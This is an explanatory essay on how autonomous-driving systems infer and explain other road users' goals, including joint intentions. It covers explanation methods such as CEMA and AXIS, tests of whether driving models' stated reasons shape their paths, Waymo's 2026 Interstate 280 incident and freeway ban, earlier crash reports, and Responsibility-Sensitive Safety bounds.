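A graph can include a second agent but no estimate of what that agent wants. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested their method on a computer game in which two agents cook and serve soup. One agent's graph recorded what its partner was carrying and which direction the partner was in. In one state, the agent stood in front of finished soup holding a dish, yet its intention value for serving was only 0.505. The partner was near the dishes and often took one, then got stuck holding it. When this happened, the agent would often stop serving to let the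 partner serve instead. The value therefore reflected the partner's habits, although the graph assigned the partner no desire.

### Wanting and being able

An intention value of 0.505 could also mean that the agent cared little about serving, because these values mix the agent's desire with its ability. Montese's proposed remedy, still in development, is the *potential intention*, the highest intention value the agent could reach by choosing the best action at every step until the desired situation.

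Here are two vehicles approaching a crosswalk, with invented values for letting a pedestrian cross:

| | Intention | Potential intention |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Vehicle 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Vehicle 1 almost always let the pedestrian cross when it could, but often the pedestrian had gone before it got there. Vehicle 2 could nearly always have let the pedestrian cross but did so only half the time.

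The comparison can't identify an agent with no choice. For reaching the end of the lane, a cyclist between two barriers might have a value and a potential intention that are both 0.99, just like a cyclist determined to get there. The software would also need the lowest value the cyclist could have reached. If that is also 0.99, the software can't infer what the cyclist wanted from the movement.

If the calculation can choose only the child's actions, the parent's habits limit the child's potential intention, as the cooking partner's habits would limit the agent's. Treating parent and child as one group agent would let the calculation choose actions for both, but the observer would first have to know that they were together.

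### CEMA: re-running the planner

Researchers with access to the planner can simulate actions that nobody recorded. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a method that explains the decisions of IGP2, the planner that infers each driver's goal separately.

Suppose a car cuts in front of the ego vehicle and slows down, the ego vehicle changes lanes, and a passenger asks why. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and runs 100 simulations of what might have happened from there. Each run draws goals and paths for the other cars from IGP2's probabilities. The ego vehicle changes lanes in some runs and stays in its lane in others.

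To find the purpose, CEMA compares the average outcomes of the two sets of runs. If the ego vehicle reaches its destination in 9 seconds with the lane change and 10 seconds without it, and little else differs, the purpose was to save time. To find causes in the surrounding traffic, CEMA describes each run with yes-or-no features, such as "vehicle 1 slows down" or "vehicle 1 turns right". It then fits a logistic regression that predicts from these features whether the ego vehicle changes lanes, and reports the features with the largest weights as the causes.

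In this scenario, CEMA answered that the lane change would reduce the time to the goal, that vehicle 1 would be slower than the ego vehicle, and that vehicle 1 would decelerate and turn right. CEMA can give the last answer because IGP2 explicitly represents what other drivers are about to do.

Gyevnar and colleagues found that the causes CEMA selected agreed with the explanations IGP2's designers had written for the four test scenarios. When they increased the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, which gave CEMA 180 features to choose from, it still identified the same main causes. These tests show that CEMA can recover the reasoning IGP2's designers expected, but they don't cover situations that would have surprised the designers.

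Two hundred people also rated CEMA's explanations alongside the best-rated ones written by other participants. When CEMA's explanations were not marked, people rated the human ones 0.22 points lower on a five-point scale. When CEMA's were in bold, the ratings did not differ significantly. Participants trusted autonomous vehicles slightly more after reading the explanations, but their trust remained low.

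### AXIS: a language model questions a simulator

CEMA requires a model that assigns probabilities to what every vehicle might do. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, drop this requirement in a system called AXIS. A language model receives a description of a driving scene and a user's question, and can then put four kinds of query to a simulator:

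- ADD puts a new vehicle with a given goal into the scene.
- REMOVE takes one vehicle out.
- WHATIF makes one vehicle do something else from a given moment.
- WHAT asks what a vehicle was doing at a given moment.

After each simulation, the language model writes an explanation and decides whether to ask another question, for up to ten rounds. In the lane-change scenario, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the ego vehicle would have stayed in its lane if vehicle 1 hadn't moved over or hadn't been there.

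Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios of up to five vehicles each. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, acted as judge. It rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against one written by an expert, and then used the explanation to predict a vehicle's goal and next action from four options. Each cell shows the result for the language model alone, then with AXIS:

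| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted correctly | Action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Perceived correctness rose for every model, by at least 7.7 per cent. But the comparison favours AXIS, because Gyevnár and colleagues reported its best round for each question and chose that round partly by its correctness score. The judge's predictions of goals and actions are a fairer test, because they weren't used to choose the round. With no explanation, the judge got 56 per cent of the goals and 53 per cent of the actions right. AXIS's explanations improved the goal predictions with four models, but the action predictions with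 only three. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so the rise from 59 to 73 per cent would mean three more correct answers.

The judge also often gave explanations lower scores for leaving out exact times and distances, details that many passengers wouldn't want. There has not yet been a test with people. The five language models, all from 2024 or 2025, are well behind current ones.

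### Removing the parent or the child

REMOVE takes out one road user at a time. Suppose AXIS could handle pedestrians and the ego vehicle has stopped for the parent and child, who are crossing side by side. If the language model removes only the parent, the vehicle still stops for the child, and if it removes only the child, the vehicle still stops for the parent. The vehicle drives on only if both are removed, so if a cause is something whose removal would have changed the outcome, neither person caused the stop.

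*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving models, has the same difficulty. It defines a road user as an "active" cause if the ego vehicle would have moved differently without that road user during the previous two seconds. Neither the parent nor the child would be active unless the car would have braked a little earlier or later for one person than for two. Read strictly, the definitions could even make both "distractors", the category for things like an irrelevant parked van. Human reviewers check every scene and would probably notice the mistake, but they would have to overrule the definition to correct it.

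CEMA doesn't remove anyone, so it could do better, depending on how the planner forecasts the pair. Suppose each person has a 95 per cent chance of crossing. If the planner samples them separately, both wait in only one run in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). There is then about a 78 per cent chance that the car stops in all 100 simulations, which would leave the regression nothing to compare. If the planner samples them as acting together, both wait in about five of the 100 runs, and the car drives on in those.

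CEMA partly avoids the first problem by making unlikely behaviour more common in its simulations. A different problem arises with the joint forecast, where "the parent crosses" and "the child crosses" are true in exactly the same runs. The regression can't separate their effects and may assign half the importance to each. A feature for "the pair crosses" would represent the cause directly.

An explanation method could also remove groups of road users. Eight road users form 28 pairs and 255 groups of any size, counting individuals. At 100 simulations per group, testing them all would take 25,500 runs, which is feasible after an incident but slow for a passenger waiting for an answer. Estimates of which road users are acting together would shorten the list by letting the software try the likely groups first.

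Removing a group shows only that the car stopped for those people, though. Two strangers who happened to cross side by side would give the same result. To find out whether a joint intention was involved, the simulation has to change what one person does and see how the other responds:

| Change to the scene | Parent and child | Two strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove either person | The car stops | The car stops |
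| Remove both | The car drives on | The car drives on |
| One turns back before stepping out | The other probably waits too | The other probably crosses |

WHATIF could make the parent turn back, but the child's response would depend on the simulator. AXIS assumes that agents choose their actions independently, given what they have observed. A simulated child could still react after seeing the parent turn, but only if the designer had given the child a reason to care where the parent was. Otherwise, the child would walk on alone, and the explanation would wrongly describe their movements as unrelated.

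Removing one person can be misleading even when the simulator links the two people's behavior. Suppose the child would never cross alone. Removing the parent makes the child wait, so the car drives on, but removing the child still leaves the parent crossing. The parent then looks like the only cause, although the car would have had to stop for either of them. An explanation should therefore include whether the remaining person could react in the simulation.

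### Driving models that state their reasons

Some newer driving systems, called *vision-language-action models*, receive camera images, write a description or a reason such as "slow down for the pedestrians at the crosswalk", and output a path. Such a model could easily write that a family was crossing together, but the text may not explain the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these systems, points out that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text.

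Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a model's stated reasons affect its planned path. They edited the reasons of four models while keeping the images the same. One edit changed the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Any new wording might disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

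AutoVLA and ORION were affected more by the presence of text than by its meaning. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved their paths by an average of 16 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did, while changing its meaning moved them 3 per cent as much. Changing the meaning had a larger effect on Alpamayo-1.5, at 14 to 19 per cent.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether a path ended up on the side that the model had stated. The results for the three models they tested on the same set of recorded drives are surprising when put next to the effect of rewriting the decision:

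| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision, relative to blanking the cameras | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's stated direction usually matched its path, including in 187 of 202 cases on a second dataset, but rewriting its decision had the smallest effect of any model tested. The driving instruction it receives could produce both the words and the path without either influencing the other. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to changes in its own words, yet whether it wrote "left" or "right" barely predicted where its path ended.

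Both results for Alpamayo-1.5 are slightly better than they look. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so 19 per cent of its effect can still be substantial. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. The direction test may also be too strict for a model that often describes small adjustments. A car that nudges right on a road bending left will still end up to the left of where it was pointing.

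Other evidence on Alpamayo-1.5 is mixed. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports results from a separate benchmark, VLADriveBench, in which the model's reasoning affected its actions in simulated driving, while ORION's didn't. That fits the editing results fairly well. But when Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene, its path didn't change. One scene isn't enough to settle the question, and the text most likely has some influence, which varies with the situation.

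Models that answer questions about causes well don't necessarily drive more accurately. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the ego vehicle and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. The correlation between these scores and the models' path errors was −0.1. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

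Perhaps training models to consider alternatives would help. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five small models on accident videos to write what would have prevented the accident before choosing whether to stop, slow down or keep going. This generally made the models more cautious. In ordinary videos without an accident, one model chose to stop or slow down 69 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent after the same training without that step.

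Oh and Lee then masked parts of the videos. People changed their decisions mostly when the mask covered the object that caused the accident. The same model changed its decision 52 per cent of the time when the mask covered either that object or the background, and 55 per cent when it covered an irrelevant object. If this model wrote that it would have kept going had the child not been there, the claim could easily be false. The largest of these models had seven billion parameters, and specialised driving models may do better.

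A model may also detect a hazard without acting on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes a hazard's presence in a model's internal representation from its effect on the path. An explanation could therefore describe a pedestrian whom the cameras captured but who had no influence on the driving.

When Manalu and colleagues removed an object from the camera images, the models stopped mentioning it, so their descriptions depend on what is visible. But the new path didn't always match the new description. The researchers used only reasons that named a single removable object, which would probably exclude "a family crossing". When they edited the text, they changed the car's decision, not a claim about who was with whom. A similar test could replace "a parent and child crossing together" with "two people crossing separately" and check whether the model still expects one to follow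 the other.

### What the planner has to record

Suppose the ego vehicle has stopped at the crossing. The parent has walked across, but the child is still at the kerb, and a passenger asks why the car isn't moving. A good answer would be, "The child is probably with the adult who has just crossed, and may follow." The planner can support this answer only if it has kept the relevant information.

The planner needs to store *goal probabilities* for the child when it makes its decision, such as the probability that the child is heading for the far kerb and the probability that the child is staying put. It should also record how well the best goal fits the child's movements, because a method like IGP2 can give a high probability to a goal that fits badly if all the others fit worse. When no goal fits, the planner can then report that the child's behaviour is unclear, just as the policy graph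 method should have reported that it found no purpose for the braking in scene 1084.

The planner also needs *team hypotheses*, with a probability for each. In this example, with invented numbers, it is 90 per cent sure that the parent and child are together. If they are, the child has an 80 per cent chance of following in the next few seconds. If they aren't, the chance is only 2 per cent, because the child has been standing still. Overall, the chance is

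0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.72

A planner that stored only its final estimate, a 72 per cent chance that the child would cross, would have enough information to make the car wait, but not to explain why a motionless child seemed likely to cross.

*Group counterfactuals* show whether the relationship between two people affected the car's decision. The explanation software could set the probability that they are a team to zero and run the planner again, which lowers the child's chance of crossing to 2 per cent. If the planner would then creep forward, the relationship was a reason for waiting, and the explanation should mention it. A few seconds earlier, when both people were stepping into the road, the car would have stopped whether or not they were together. Removing both of them would confirm that the car stopped for them, but their relationship would be irrelevant to that decision, even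 if mentioning it sounded natural.

The explanation should also include uncertainty. A passenger needs only words like "probably" and "may", but an investigator would want the 90 and 80 per cent figures separately, because an error about who is together needs a different fix from an error about how soon children follow their parents. They would also need the list of goals and teams that the planner considered, to check whether the right one was missing.

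Finally, someone has to *check the explanation against the planner's computation*. The software that writes the explanation should read the stored values that the planner used, and any re-run should start from the same scene and estimates. CEMA uses a fixed set of grammatical rules to turn its results into sentences, partly because a language model might add claims that the results don't support. A language model could still phrase the answer if another program checked each claim against the stored values.

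This is harder for a model that goes from images to a path without explicit goals or teams. Developers can edit its stated reasons, or the images, and see whether the path changes as it should. *Drive the Thoughts* studies a more limited check, made while the car is driving, that compares the stated reason with the planned path. It could catch a mismatch such as a stated decision to stop and a path that keeps going. It would be less useful for a model like AutoVLA, whose stated direction usually matches its path even though rewriting the decision has little effect on the path.

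## Deployed vehicles: incidents, recalls and safety records

When a robotaxi drives badly in public, outsiders seldom see what its planner computed and usually have to judge from video and official statements. They had to do this after a driverless Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic near San Francisco.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was clearing debris from northbound Interstate 280. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, explains that officers do this with a *traffic break*. Patrol cars slow down in front of the traffic, sometimes to a stop, and may swerve between lanes to prevent anyone from passing. This keeps the road ahead of them empty until the hazard is gone.

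The Waymo reached the line of held traffic near John Daly Boulevard. In Potter's account, it edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, an officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo settled back into its lane. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes bolder driving, in which the car tried to speed past in the fast lane and then to get around the officer who swerved. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the car used its turn signal at one point. The highway patrol confirmed that several officers had moved their cars to block the Waymo, and said they had no contact with the company before or afterwards.

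This can be read as a failure to recognize a joint intention. The officers were working together to hold back everyone behind them. Software that forecast each patrol car separately might have identified only slow vehicles with a usable gap between them.

Suppose two patrol cars each have a 90 per cent chance (an invented figure) of staying out of the gap for the next few seconds. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an 81 per cent chance that the gap stays open. That could be accurate as long as nobody approaches. But if the officers are jointly committed to holding the traffic, one of them will almost certainly close the gap when a car heads for it, so the forecast would stop being accurate once the ego vehicle acted on it.

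However, no public document records what the Waymo inferred, and other explanations also fit the video. The car may not have recognised the patrol cars as police, and Barmann asks whether it needs to see flashing lights to do so. It may have recognised them but treated them like broken-down vehicles, which a driver is supposed to go around. Or it may have inferred that the officers wanted everyone to wait, but its planner gave this too little weight.

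The car could also have made the right decision without inferring a joint intention. A single officer can run a traffic break by weaving across all the lanes, and the car would only need to infer that this officer wanted to hold back everyone behind. Waymo might be able to use the car's logs to tell these explanations apart, but only if the planner recorded its hypotheses about goals and teams.

### California's freeway restriction

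On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson told KQED in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the traffic break contributed to the decision, but the main reason was that Waymo's cars kept driving into active construction zones. Three had recently entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

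Waymo had already tried to fix this. After similar incidents on 18 May, it stopped freeway rides until late July and recalled its cars to change the software. Elliot Slade, a passenger on one drive in May, told ABC7 that the car went through the cones and then sped up (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026).

Reports disagree about when the Burlingame incident happened, so it is unclear whether it came before or after Waymo's software fix. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to 5 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a federal recall filing that lists at least eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce such entries, but three cars entered a coned-off closure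 a few days later. If those were the Burlingame cars, the update had not solved the problem.

Waymo responded that the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but continued to serve over half a million trips a week on surface streets and to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. On 19 November, it filed two recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns some cars' failure to stay stopped at intersections where police direct traffic by hand. As of 30 November, Waymo had no fix for the closed-lane problem.

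The hand-signal recall is closer than the other to what happened on Interstate 280, since officers were telling drivers to wait in both situations. But a traffic break can happen without an intersection or cones, so neither recall clearly covers it.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the department will review the corrective measures and decide whether to let the cars return. It has not announced a date.

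Officers could in principle tell the company what they are doing, so that the car wouldn't have to infer it. Since July, California has required operators to run an emergency line that lets first responders reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. Maxwell reports that officials can also order a company to clear an area within two minutes. But a car at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so in a traffic break set up at short notice it would still have to recognise the patrol cars' purpose itself.

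### Three earlier prediction errors

Official reports on three earlier cases describe more of what the software predicted. In the most serious case, on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

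Uber's software predicted paths partly from goals. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. It gave an object classed as "other" no goal and usually treated it as stationary. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The board's timeline includes these moments:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
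|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane, or none |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but each time it changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Those positions would have shown her moving steadily across the road. When the software finally detected the danger, a feature meant to prevent false alarms delayed any braking for another second. The board gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to monitor the road while she looked at her phone. The faulty prediction was one of several failures, and an unusually clear example of software assigning someone the wrong goal.

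In the second case, on 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco, injuring no one. Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars. According to Cruise, the car had earlier detected both sections of the bus and identified them as joined. When the bus pulled out ahead, its rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the hidden front section, so the car braked too late, even though the rear section was visibly slowing down.

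In the third, on 11 December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup sat at an angle across a traffic lane and a central turn lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo said the collisions happened because its software mispredicted the pickup's motion when the pickup and the tow truck remained pointed in different directions. It updated the software and, in February 2024, filed a recall covering 444 vehicles.

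In the bus and tow-truck cases, the software misjudged how connected objects move. Cruise's software had correctly grouped the two sections of the bus but relied on the wrong one. Waymo's probably predicted that the pickup would go roughly where it was pointing, but the pickup had no driver steering it and so no goal to infer. Better goal recognition would have helped little in either case. In Tempe, by contrast, the software needed a better estimate of where one person was going.

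The patrol cars on Interstate 280 don't fit neatly into either category. They formed a single barrier, but a rule for trailers wouldn't apply because nothing physical joined them. A towed pickup has to follow the truck, whereas officers close a gap only because they share a purpose. That purpose would also be harder to learn from past movement, since the patrol cars may hold steady positions until someone tries to pass.

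### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's overall safety record is the main evidence against reading too much into these incidents. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles. An 82% reduction that amounts to 841 crashes implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports larger reductions for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

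Waymo made this comparison itself, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical because data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. However, only a very large error in the comparison would remove a difference of this size.

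Waymo's safety record makes it implausible that its cars generally misjudge other road users. It doesn't show that they infer goals well, since a car that reacts quickly and slows down near everyone could avoid most crashes without doing so. The published rates also don't separate cases involving a parent and child from cases involving two strangers.

A rare failure could also persist without affecting the rates much. If a Waymo mishandled a traffic break once every 10 million miles and one in ten of these errors injured someone, there would be about 27 errors and 3 injury crashes over 271 million miles. The reduction would still round to 82 per cent. The real incident on Interstate 280 injured nobody, so it doesn't appear in the injury figures.

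Incidents have the opposite limitation, because they record failures and omit successes. The video shows that a Waymo can try to pass a traffic break, but people don't post videos of Waymos waiting behind the patrol cars. The count of closed-lane entries is also hard to turn into a rate. At half a million trips a week, eight entries between 1 October and 6 November come to roughly one in 330,000 trips, but most of those trips went nowhere near a closed freeway lane. If the cars met 1,000 such lanes, they failed at 0.8 per cent of them, and if they met 100, at 8 per cent.

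Watching an incident from outside can't establish its cause inside the vehicle's software. A video of the Tempe crash would have shown only that the car didn't slow down. Investigators could identify the wrong goals the software had inferred because they had its classifications and predicted paths, second by second.

### Bounding what others may do

Some engineers try to make safety depend less on inferring other road users' goals. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. It defines the range of behaviour that can reasonably be expected of other road users, and requires the autonomous vehicle to stay safe whatever they do within that range.

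For a car following another, RSS gives a minimum distance:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at rate B, as hard as it reasonably might. The following car keeps accelerating at a for its response time ρ and then brakes at a rate of at least b. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

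If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the distance the following car must keep depends on how hard the front car could brake, whatever its driver's reason for braking. Suppose the following car has a response time of 1 second, accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time (a), and then brakes at 4 or more (b). If the front car can brake at up to 8 (B), the following car must stay at least 56.5 metres back. If the front car could brake no harder than 4, the distance would fall to 31.5 metres.

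IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out which assumptions of this kind a safety model should consider in common situations, such as how fast other road users may travel and how hard they may brake. It leaves open the numerical values, which determine whether the resulting driving is practical. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap of 56.5 metres, and the ego vehicle would have to drop back each time.

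The difficulty is greater with pedestrians. Suppose someone is standing 2 metres from the ego vehicle's path, and the vehicle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Ignoring the vehicle's length, it can pass at up to 36 km/h and still stop in time if the person may step out at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second. If the person may run at 3 metres per second, the limit is about 7 km/h. A city taxi that passed everyone on a pavement that slowly would be nearly useless, but the walking limit would be dangerous for a child who might run out. To choose between the limits, the vehicle has to estimate who is standing there and perhaps whether a parent is holding the child's hand, so it still needs some of the inference that the bound was meant to avoid.

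Bounds have an advantage with groups. If the parent and the child can each reach only certain places in the next two seconds, then anything they do together stays within those places. A vehicle that is safe for every combination of those places doesn't need to infer that they are a pair. But it also prepares for very unlikely combinations, such as the two running in opposite directions.

The same approach would probably have helped with the articulated bus, because the minimum distance depends on the measured speed of whatever is directly ahead. It would have helped with the towed pickup only if the assumptions allowed a vehicle to travel at an angle to the direction it faced. In Tempe, a limit based on how far any object might move sideways could have made the car slow down before it had a stable classification of Herzberg.

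On Interstate 280, a bound would have specified how much room the Waymo had to leave around each patrol car. If the gap between the patrol cars was wide enough, the Waymo could have driven through it slowly and obeyed every distance rule, yet still entered the road that the officers were keeping clear. Engineers could add a rule against passing police cars that are holding back traffic, but to follow it, the car would first have to recognise when police cars are doing this.
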